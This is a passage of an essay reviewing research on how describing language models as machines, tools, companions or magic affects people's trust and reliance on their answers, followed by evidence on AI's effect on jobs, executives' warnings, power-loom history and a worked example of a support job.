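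Some uses also offer no way to measure how well the model performs. A woman who asks a chatbot to help write her father's eulogy has no set of old eulogies with correct answers to test it on, and she won't write another. She can judge the draft because she knew him, which is again knowledge of the subject, not the model. A company deciding whether to enter a new market will learn how that decision turned out only once, years later. People have to use judgment in such cases, but Kahneman and Klein's conditions give little reason to think that an experienced AI user will judge the advice better than an experienced businessperson.

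### Losing the ability to check

Because users must rely on their knowledge of the subject, another of Mollick's worries becomes more serious. He points out that whenever people hand work to AI, they lose a chance to develop the expertise they need to evaluate that work, and he asks how they can then learn to verify work in a field they haven't mastered.

For example, Mollick could tell that the error the critique found in his tables was real because he had spent more than a year on that paper. A student who had always let a model do the statistics might have had little basis for accepting or rejecting the critique. Mollick doesn't measure this loss of skill. One developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, but disliking work without AI is different from losing the ability to do it.

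The danger also depends on whether checking takes the same skill as doing the work. Someone who can't find a proof can still run a proof checker, and a shopkeeper who can't build a spreadsheet can confirm that its total matches the till. But people who review code or research mostly learn what to look for by making the mistakes themselves. Chen and Stratton's results suggest that demand for this kind of review is growing just as agents take over the work through which people used to learn it.

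Airport security has dealt with a similar shortage of feedback, since a screener may go years without seeing a real weapon. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A company could plant known errors in AI-written work in the same way. If its reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) and 21 real ones, there were probably about 30 real errors (21 / 0.7), so they missed about nine. The estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. But the reviewers would find out which planted errors they had missed, feedback they don't get in their ordinary work. If the company repeated the exercise every year, a falling catch rate would be a sign that Mollick's worry was coming true there.

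## How descriptions change what people believe and trust

People who want to demystify language models expect users who think of a model as a person, an oracle or a kind of magic to rely on it too much and miss more errors they should have caught. Researchers have tested parts of this expectation. Some described a system to people in different ways and recorded how much they trusted it. Others asked people what they already believed about AI and checked whether those beliefs were related to how they used it.

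### Trusting a model the right amount

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone may say in a survey that they don't trust chatbots and still follow a chatbot's directions to the airport.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system's answers when they are likely to be right and not when they are likely to be wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) takes the idea from a model by Lee and See. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have studied underreliance less, though it can do as much harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their competence tended to reject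 AI recommendations they should have accepted.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. Another user rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 5 of the 80 right ones. Because each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one produces the right one, so this user scores 75 + 15 = 90. For any user,

score = model's right answers − right answers rejected + wrong answers rejected

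Becoming more suspicious therefore helps only if the user rejects more wrong answers than right ones. Someone who rejects 20 answers at random will reject about 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones, scoring 80 − 16 + 4 = 68. This user and the one who scored 90 both accepted 80 answers out of 100, and they might report the same trust in the model on a survey. Researchers therefore can't tell whether someone's trust is calibrated from stated trust and the acceptance rate alone. They also have to record which answers the person accepts.

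### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of the effects of descriptions in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They ran the first of two experiments in November 2024, randomly assigning 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. One video presented models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they are good for. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The researchers based these presentations on Dennett's stances and kept the videos otherwise as similar as they could, with the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data.

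Afterwards, participants rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 versus 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62), while ratings of bodily ones such as tiredness stayed close to 1. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so the video also affected beliefs about capacities it hadn't mentioned. The average emotional rating was still near the bottom of the scale, so the five-minute video made people slightly more willing to attribute feelings to models but convinced few that models have them.

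The companion video most increased belief that language models have minds, but its viewers reported the least trust in the models' output, at 4.31 out of 7. Viewers of the tool video reported the most, at 4.77, with the other two groups in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 with no video). The survey did not test whether this confidence was justified.

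Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a prewritten reply from an invented model called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong and half contained a contradiction, with contradictory replies as likely to be right as consistent ones. One contradictory reply included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the authorities had banned diving there.

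Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 74.4 percent after the tool video to 76.6 percent after the companion video, and the differences were not statistically significant. Theta was right half the time, so every group relied on it too much, including the group that saw no video. Participants agreed with its wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which people tend to hold mistaken beliefs.

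The machine video's one effect was a larger drop in agreement with Theta when its replies were contradictory. Among viewers of that video, agreement fell from 87 percent for consistent replies to 57 percent for contradictory ones, compared with a fall from 85 to 62 percent across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

That may be right, but the extra vigilance could not raise scores in this experiment. Half of the contradictory replies were correct, so participants who could not tell which ones would score 50 percent on them whatever share they accepted. In ordinary use, a contradiction probably signals an error. If only 30 percent of contradictory replies were correct, someone who accepted 62 percent of them at random would get about 45 in 100 right, and someone who accepted 57 percent would get about 47, which is a small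 benefit. The machine video also did not protect participants against replies that were consistent but wrong, which are harder to notice.

Using the model weakened some of the effects on belief. Participants who answered the factual questions before rating systems like Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them straight after the video. The average was 5.41 rather than 5.83 in the companion group, and 4.79 rather than 5.33 in the tool group. A description heard once may therefore matter less to people who use a model every day, though Chen and colleagues did not follow anyone over time.

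### Human-like words, voices and warmth

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested the wording of product descriptions in an older experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They asked 954 people to choose between invented products presented in pairs, such as two shopping assistants or two online tools for diagnosing illness. In each pair, one randomly chosen product was described in human terms and the other was not. The human terms presented a product as something that thinks, acts on its own initiative, has a body part such as neurons, or talks with its users.

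When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 percent. The difference from an even split was not statistically significant, and with so many choices, an average advantage of more than about three points is unlikely. The result is more interesting because one of the researchers, Emily Bender, advises writers to avoid human terms for AI.

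The averages hid opposite effects for different products. Human terms made recommendation systems and personal assistants more attractive for personal use in both rounds of the experiment, even though the researchers had switched from words about thinking to words about acting. The kind of product therefore seems to have mattered more than the kind of wording. In the first round, human terms made a pair of drone products less attractive. Participants had to choose one product even if they trusted neither, and several explained that they had picked the lesser evil, so choosing a product did not always mean trusting it. The products also did not exist, so the experiment could not test whether people would trust their answers too much.

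In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 American adults a system's answers to 20 questions about cooking, careers, travel, illness and medication. For some participants, a synthetic voice read each answer aloud as the text appeared. The answers began with "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others.

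The choice between "I" and "the system" made no difference to how human the system seemed. The voice made it seem slightly more human and led people to rate its answers as slightly more accurate. Since the words were identical with and without the voice, nothing in the answers justified the extra trust. The effect was about the same for every age group. Overall, participants aged 18 to 26 found the system less human-like and less trustworthy than older people did, but they were not more careful on every topic. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), the oldest group was more likely to want to check answers about health and medication, while the youngest was more likely to check those about cooking.

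A chatbot's warmth and competence have different effects on how much people trust it and how human it seems. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 115 people, most of them young, chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 model. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the model to show a low, medium or high level of warmth and of competence, in every combination. Participants then rated the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7. Going from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. The change in warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, but competence had no clear effect on those ratings.

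The other participants talked to versions that differed in empathy. People trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it showed it had understood what they felt. When it expressed the feeling itself, it seemed more human, but people trusted it no more. The traits that make a chatbot seem human therefore only partly overlap with those that make people trust it.

Kadambi and colleagues changed the chatbot's behavior, not its description. Trusting a more competent chatbot is usually sensible, so their result would be worrying only if people were responding to an appearance of competence that the answers didn't justify, which can't be determined from ratings. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a research review, also found that human-like features had mixed effects on trust in experiments. In one of these experiments, describing a system as more human affected whether people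 took its advice only when the analysis controlled for how competent they thought it was.

### Attributing intelligence and attributing feelings

If seeming capable matters more than seeming human, people who think a model is intelligent should take more of its advice than people who think it is conscious. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 Americans in the summer of 2024.

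Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control the advice. Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable they thought ChatGPT was of consciousness, of ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and of ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. Half gave these ratings before the quiz and half after.

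When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. For participants who thought it had almost no feelings, a 10-point higher intelligence rating was associated with switching about 3 percentage points more often. Participants who gave it higher ratings for experience switched slightly less often. Ratings of consciousness had a weak negative correlation with switching, and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional system as volatile or biased, at least on matters of fact.

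People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often in the quiz. A survey without the quiz would have supported a different conclusion. Every result that consists only of ratings therefore calls for caution, including those of Kadambi and colleagues and the product choices in the 2024 experiment.

These results are all correlations. The study did not manipulate whether participants believed ChatGPT was intelligent, and good past experience with it, for example, may lead some people both to rate it highly and to follow its advice. The quiz also gave participants no way to improve their scores through good judgment about when to switch. The advice was right 62.5 percent of the time and participants' own first answers 62.7 percent, so when the two disagreed, each was about equally likely to be right. After taking advice,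 participants scored 63.1 percent, almost the same as before. The quiz measured how much people deferred to ChatGPT but did not define how much they should have.

Participants who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more likely to follow it, which bears on calibration. People also did not switch less in the second half of the quiz, after seeing a good deal of wrong advice. They had no way to know it was wrong, because they never saw the correct answers.

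### AI literacy and the sense of magic

Most of the evidence about seeing AI as magical comes from research on AI literacy, meaning objective knowledge of how AI systems work as measured by a test. Many people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Marketing, asked 301 people online, and 64 percent predicted this. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI. Seven studies then found mostly the reverse:

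| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness to use AI | Result for higher AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of people agreeing with four favorable statements about AI | Less willing |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Use of a chatbot for four writing assignments | Less willing |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in six months | Less use |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks | Less willing |
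| 5 | 1,000 people online | Ratings of the four statements from Study 1 | Slightly less willing |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks | Less willing, but with a smaller gap for objective tasks |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preference for AI over a person in ten tasks | Less willing if the task seemed to need human traits, more willing if not |

In Study 1, Tully and colleagues measured each country's AI literacy with an index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity. In a country with twice the score of another, agreement with statements such as that AI products make life easier was about 6 percentage points lower. Richer countries tend to have more AI expertise, which explains part of the difference, but about two thirds of it remained after the researchers accounted for income, education and life expectancy.

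The other studies tested individuals. In Study 2, students saw a one-page report written by ChatGPT and then said how they would use such a system for assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. The options ranged from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. Students who answered ten more of the 25 test questions correctly were about half a step lower on this five-step scale. Study 3 asked about past use rather than intended use, and the link held even after the researchers accounted for general knowledge, gender, readiness to adopt new technology and the desire to do things for oneself.

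In Studies 4 and 5, Tully and colleagues looked for the reason. Participants who knew less about AI agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". The researchers then estimated how much of the link between literacy and willingness this sense of magic explained. In Study 4, each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a drop of 0.10 in the preference for AI, on a scale of 1 to 7. The sense of magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of that drop, or at most about a third. In Study 5, the whole drop was only 0.04, and a path from magic to feelings of awe could account for at least half of it.

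In Study 5, people with lower AI literacy were more afraid that AI would turn against humans or make humans obsolete, and they thought it less capable of tasks such as composing a song or flying a plane. They were still more willing to use it. Someone can therefore find AI magical without believing it is very good at anything, so the magical framing is quite different in practice from the superintelligent one.

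Study 7 gave the strongest support for the explanation. Each task came in two versions, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. For news, for example, some people considered AI for writing an opinionated editorial, which seems to need beliefs, and others considered it for checking facts and sources. Preference for AI was about 0.7 points lower for tasks like the editorial, and about 0.5 points higher for tasks like the fact-checking, in a participant who got 13 of the 17 test questions right than in one who got 7. If knowledge of AI simply put people off, preference would have been lower for both kinds of task.

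But the researchers randomly assigned only the task. They measured AI literacy and the sense of magic but, as they acknowledge, did not manipulate either, because it is hard to teach people much about AI in a short session. People who score well on a literacy test differ from others in many ways, and researchers can't control for all of them. People who enjoy using AI may also come to describe it as magical, rather than enjoying it because it seems magical.

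The results may also apply less to chatbots than to other products. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) analyzed the five kinds of tool in Study 3 separately. The link was strong for image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. The estimated chance that someone had never used such a tool was 50 percent for people with very low literacy scores and 82 percent for those with very high ones. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the figures were 27 and 35 percent, and the link was not significant after adjustment for age, income and some other traits. It was significant with the original controls, so Inouzhe Valdes does not rule out a link. Study 2, which was about a chatbot, also suggests that there is one.

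Being willing to use AI is different from trusting it too much. A student who has a chatbot write a poem about Venice may be avoiding work, but she has not accepted a false statement. The literacy studies did not record whether anyone believed a wrong answer.

### What makes people accept wrong answers

Experiments suggest that people rely on AI too much even when nobody has described it to them in grand terms. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could answer questions or admit that they did not know. Participants with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting ignorance. When they were not paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI and got fewer of them right, but felt more confident. Some must therefore have given up correct answers to follow the advice.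 Paying for accuracy made participants seek less advice and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience with a model. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of these with a model, for up to five minutes each, before answering again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time for some participants, half the time for others, and never for the rest.

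When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they then accepted the reliable model's advice 67 percent of the time and the unreliable model's 21 percent. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded participants 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent. On average, participants without feedback could not usefully judge whether a model was reliable after arguing with it for up to five minutes. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs prompt, clear feedback.

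Even with feedback, participants learned to calibrate their trust only crudely. The user who scored 90 in the example of 100 questions could tell the same model's right answers from its wrong ones, but Jones and colleagues found only limited signs of this ability. Models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if the participant had already been very confident of an answer. In one conversation, a model that had been right four times talked a participant out of a correct answer. A good record makes a model more persuasive even when it is wrong, so a user can trust it reasonably and still make a mistake.

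In a comparison with human advisers, participants accepted the model's advice 83 percent of the time and another participant's advice 65 percent of the time. They may have expected more of an AI, but the model may also have argued better. Jones and colleagues varied accuracy, feedback and the type of adviser, but not how they described the model. We therefore cannot tell from their results how much of the 48 percent, if any, comes from people seeing AI as a person or a superior intelligence.

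Feedback opened a 46-point gap between a reliable and an unreliable model. In the experiment with Theta, the choice of video changed overall reliance by about 2 points and reliance on contradictory answers by a little more. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but whether users find out that an answer was wrong seems to matter much more than what someone told them about the model beforehand.

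### Whether demystifying improves calibration

Teaching people how models work is a common proposal for reducing overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends explaining how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI literacy adjusts trust rather than simply raising it. It cites a study in which people with stronger general digital skills tended to trust medical AI more, while those with higher AI literacy tended to trust it less. It also describes moderately literate users as having the best-calibrated trust, because novices may reject AI altogether and very experienced users may rely on it too much.

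The seventh literacy study partly fits this argument, because people who knew more about AI were more selective about which tasks to give it. But being selective helps only if people choose tasks that AI does well. Better-informed people were keener to have AI check facts and less keen to have it write an editorial, yet it isn't clear that current models are more reliable at checking facts than at writing editorials.

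Warning people about the risks of language models can lower their trust without improving their judgment. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on health information in which such a warning reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations. About two thirds of the people who had not read the warning trusted models more than the typical person who had. The warning did not make people in general more confident about when to rely on AI. People with higher AI literacy did gain confidence, while those with lower literacy gained none and lost more trust. The warning also made people reconsider whether to use a chatbot or a search engine for medical questions, but they still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship.

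People can be confident about when to rely on AI and still be wrong, so even the better-informed group may not have improved. A general loss of trust can also do harm. In the example of 100 questions, suppose a warning led the user who accepts every answer to reject 10 at random. About 8 of these would be right and 2 wrong, so the score would fall from 80 to 74. The same warning would help if the model were right less than half the time. Users can't work out which situation they are in from a warning that AI can make mistakes.

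The machine video is the best evidence that explaining how AI works can sharpen people's judgment, but it helped only with answers that contradicted themselves. Otherwise, demystifying AI seems mainly to change how much people want to use it and for what. If the literacy studies reflect cause and effect, people who learn more about AI will want to use it less for poems and funny stories and more for calculation and checking.

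Describing a model as highly intelligent probably threatens calibrated trust more than the other two grander descriptions do. People who attributed more intelligence to a model tended to take its advice more, and competent behavior raised trust almost four times as much as warm behavior did. This evidence is indirect, because neither Colombatto and colleagues nor Kadambi and colleagues told participants that a model was superintelligent. But models can be very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a user who has heard, correctly, that a model proved a famous theorem may trust it too much on local voting rules.

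Human-like descriptions clearly changed what people believed about models' minds but had little effect on whether they accepted factual answers. The descriptions may matter more when someone asks for marriage advice or depends on a chatbot for company, but geography quizzes don't test those situations. People who saw AI as more magical also tended to want to use it more, especially for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but the literacy studies give no evidence that seeing AI as magical makes people believe false answers.

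The content of an explanation also matters for calibration. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* suggests giving the public simple summaries of how well models perform, since few people know what a benchmark score means for them. Such summaries would demystify a model more usefully than an account of its layers and parameters. For example, a voter who knows that about one in seven chatbot answers on voting were wrong or outdated in October 2026 has a reason to call the election office.

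## Whether descriptions drive fear of losing work

People who want to demystify language models also blame grand descriptions for making workers needlessly afraid. On their account, when companies and journalists describe models as superhuman or humanlike, workers come to fear that a model could replace them entirely, not just take over parts of their jobs. Some then switch careers, avoid a field they had meant to enter, or accept worse pay because they think they have no bargaining power.

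The effect shrinks if any step is weak. Suppose a description convinced 10 percent of workers that a model could replace them, half of those workers became afraid, and a fifth of those who became afraid changed their plans. The description would have changed the plans of 1 percent of workers (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2).

### Human-like wording and beliefs about replacement

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested part of the first step on 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. One group read articles that described language models in human-like terms, saying for example that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do". A second group read the same articles in plainer words, with "the mechanisms behind them" in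 place of that phrase. Two more groups read articles about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, one group in human-like language and the other in plain language.

Several questions were about work. Participants said whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, whether they would prefer it to a human one, and whether it would replace experts and human contact more generally. The researchers combined the answers into one score and calculated

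effect = (after − before) for human-like wording − (after − before) for plain wording

The evidence favored descriptions having little or no effect on fear of losing work, for both language models and recommendation systems. Describing language models in human-like terms may have changed views of how good AI teachers will become, but the evidence was weak, and this was one of 13 outcomes.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They came away with a much darker view of AI's effect on society. Their views on replacing workers hardly moved. Hou and colleagues express the strength of such evidence as a ratio:

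Bayes factor = P(results | no effect) / P(results | some effect)

The ratio for the work score was about 7, so someone who began with even odds should now be about 88 percent confident (7/8) that the articles had no meaningful effect on that score.

This result counts against the demystifiers but doesn't rule out their view. The questions were about doctors and teachers, not the participants' own jobs. The danger articles were about catastrophe, and a description of AI as a brilliant and tireless office worker might have had more effect. Both versions of the language model articles included the claim that nobody fully understands the models, so the comparison didn't test the magical framing. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a single reading session can't reproduce the effect of years of headlines.

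The later steps have even less support. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more afraid it would make humans obsolete, but this is a correlation, and that fear is different from worrying about being able to pay the rent. None of these researchers measured whether a description changed anyone's career plans or the lowest pay they would accept.

Fear about work is common. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports that 62 percent of French people in a 2025 survey thought AI puts jobs at risk. The figure doesn't show how many feared for their own jobs, or why. Some may have been listening to employers. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. An employee of such a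 firm could reasonably worry without having heard a model called superhuman.

### What has happened to jobs

Whether the fear is needless depends partly on the labor market. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyzes payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Employment at the sampled firms rose by about 6 percent between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 percent.

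Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If both had started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, and the gap is

1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19

The widely reported figure of 19 percent measures how far young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind their peers, so reading it as the share of jobs lost overstates the decline. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

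Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of their findings support that explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms or account for remote work. The declines are also greatest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks better. Other findings weaken the case. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the paper, that no single study can settle the question.

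Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports a similar change in hiring in France. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks than in others. Fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms. If a firm hires ten fewer young people in a year and ten fewer employees leave, its size doesn't change, but ten young people have missed out on jobs there. The comparison between firms can't show what either group would have done without AI.

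Some of the press coverage was more alarming than the study. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026) states in its headline that AI has "destroyed" 75,000 permanent jobs a year. A reader who accurately understands how language models work could still get an exaggerated fear from that headline, and a lesson on tokens would not correct it.

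Canadian evidence gives less reason to blame AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) covers a Statistics Canada study of labor force surveys up to August 2026. In jobs with little exposure to AI, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent. In jobs where AI could more easily substitute for people, it fell only from 3.2 to 3 percent. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. But a problem confined to recent graduates could be hard to see in such a wide age range. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said that tariffs and changes in immigration make AI's effect hard to isolate.

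The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while people lost or left jobs at similar rates in both. This may be consistent with Statistics Canada's findings. If employers in an occupation hire 300 people a month and the number of applicants rises from 1,000 to 1,500, hiring stays the same but an applicant's chance of getting a job falls from 30 to 20 percent. The Bank also measures the worsening from 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not explain all of it.

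Call centers show the clearest decline in a whole occupation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any quarter from 2009 until then. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to move with other office work, but since ChatGPT's launch it has stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office jobs therefore can't explain the decline. Another change specific to call centers might still explain it, such as companies steering customers to apps, and Revelio Labs says only that the decline "coincided with" the rise of chatbots.

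In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of the workers who change roles move into technical support, software and similar jobs where median pay is higher. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Yet outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes information technology and other business services, so call center employment could be shrinking even as the total grows. Work may also be moving between countries, and translation tools could shift some jobs from the United States to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. Fortune also cites earlier research in which automatic translation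 of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent.

The fear that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work is mistaken. A 22-year-old looking for a first office job in an occupation exposed to AI has better reason to worry, though nobody has established how much of the difficulty of finding one is due to AI.

### Warnings from the heads of AI companies

Some of the boldest predictions about jobs come from the people who sell the models. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sam Altman predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

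Amodei defended the warning by saying that people who build the technology have a duty to be honest about what they expect. His argument has some merit, because AI companies see new models months before the public does, and a warning gives students and governments time to prepare. The warning could also hurt the company, because frightened voters may demand restrictions on its products. Benjamin Todd's scoring showed that company leaders' recent forecasts of AI progress were more accurate than most people's, though the forecasts he scored were more about benchmarks and revenue than employment.

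Critics see warnings of job losses as a sales pitch, because an employer who believes that a model can do the work of half the junior staff has a strong reason to buy it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of presenting AI as so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang also has an interest, since Nvidia sells chips across the AI industry and would lose sales in a slowdown.

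A warning can be both sincere and good for business, so we can't judge its accuracy from the speaker's motives. Altman's prediction can be compared with the figures, and an occupation 5 percent below its peak is far from gone. The period Amodei's warning covers won't end for years. The American figures are consistent with the early part of the decline he warns of, but equally consistent with a decline that levels off.

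The other accusation concerns employers more than AI companies. The French Treasury thinks the first layoffs attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and information technology, but it adds that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs made for other reasons. Chief executives have a motive to do this, because citing AI makes them seem ahead of competitors, while citing weak sales worries investors.

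Blaming AI for the fall in hiring of Canadian programmers may be an example of the same confusion, without any deceit. Hiring rates in coding-intensive jobs fell from above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021 to 2.5 percent just before ChatGPT, and then to 1.9 percent in 2026, so most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. Mehdi told CityNews that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and later adjusted.

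When a company says that AI made a layoff necessary, employees can ask whether the work is still getting done, and who or what is doing it. If 60 clerks now process as many insurance claims as 100 did, and software handles the rest, the explanation is probably true. If the company has closed the department and stopped selling that insurance, the explanation is probably false. A company might also lay people off to pay for data centers, in which case AI would be the reason for the layoffs even though it hadn't taken over any of the work.

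### Power looms

The main objection to the demystifiers' argument is that a machine can take someone's job without having a mind. Power looms spread through the British cotton industry in the early nineteenth century, and by the usual estimates the number of hand-loom cotton weavers fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to about 40,000 by 1850. Nobody thought the loom was a person or a superior intelligence, and people could see how it worked. Weavers' pay fell sharply long before most of them had left the trade. They accepted worse terms because they were competing with cheaper cloth, not because of exaggerated descriptions of the loom.

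Calling a language model "only an algorithm" gives a translator or a paralegal no reason to worry less about losing work. Superhuman ability doesn't necessarily displace people. Chess engines have been stronger than every human champion for years, and people still pay to watch human players.

The later history of weaving is more encouraging. The economist James Bessen calculates that machines removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers in American factories grew. Employment depends on two quantities:

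jobs = output × labor per unit of output

When the labor needed per yard of cloth falls to a fiftieth, output has to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers at work. As cloth became cheaper, demand grew that much, but demand for answered calls or tax returns may not grow nearly as much. The growth in factory jobs also did little to help a 50-year-old hand-loom weaver who lived far from the factories.

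### One support job, task by task

A worker who wants to know where they stand can start by dividing the job into tasks. Suppose that an internet provider employs 20 support agents and buys a chatbot that also writes up calls. With invented figures, one agent's week might change like this:

| Task | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets and questions about bills | 14 | 2 |
| Finding the cause of faults | 10 | 7 |
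| Angry customers and cancellations | 8 | 8 |
| Notes after each call | 6 | 1 |
| Training new agents | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

The software can't replace any agent completely, but it halves the work. If the number of customers stays the same, the company needs 10 agents instead of 20. If better service brings in enough customers to raise the workload by 30 percent, the company needs 13.

If the chatbot invents refund rules so often that an agent has to approve its replies, the 14 hours might fall only to 9. Each agent then has 27 hours of work left, and with the same growth the company needs about 18 people. Five jobs out of 20 therefore depend on the error rate for billing questions and on how much a wrong answer costs. Nobody can work out either figure from whether the model is an algorithm or something like a mind.

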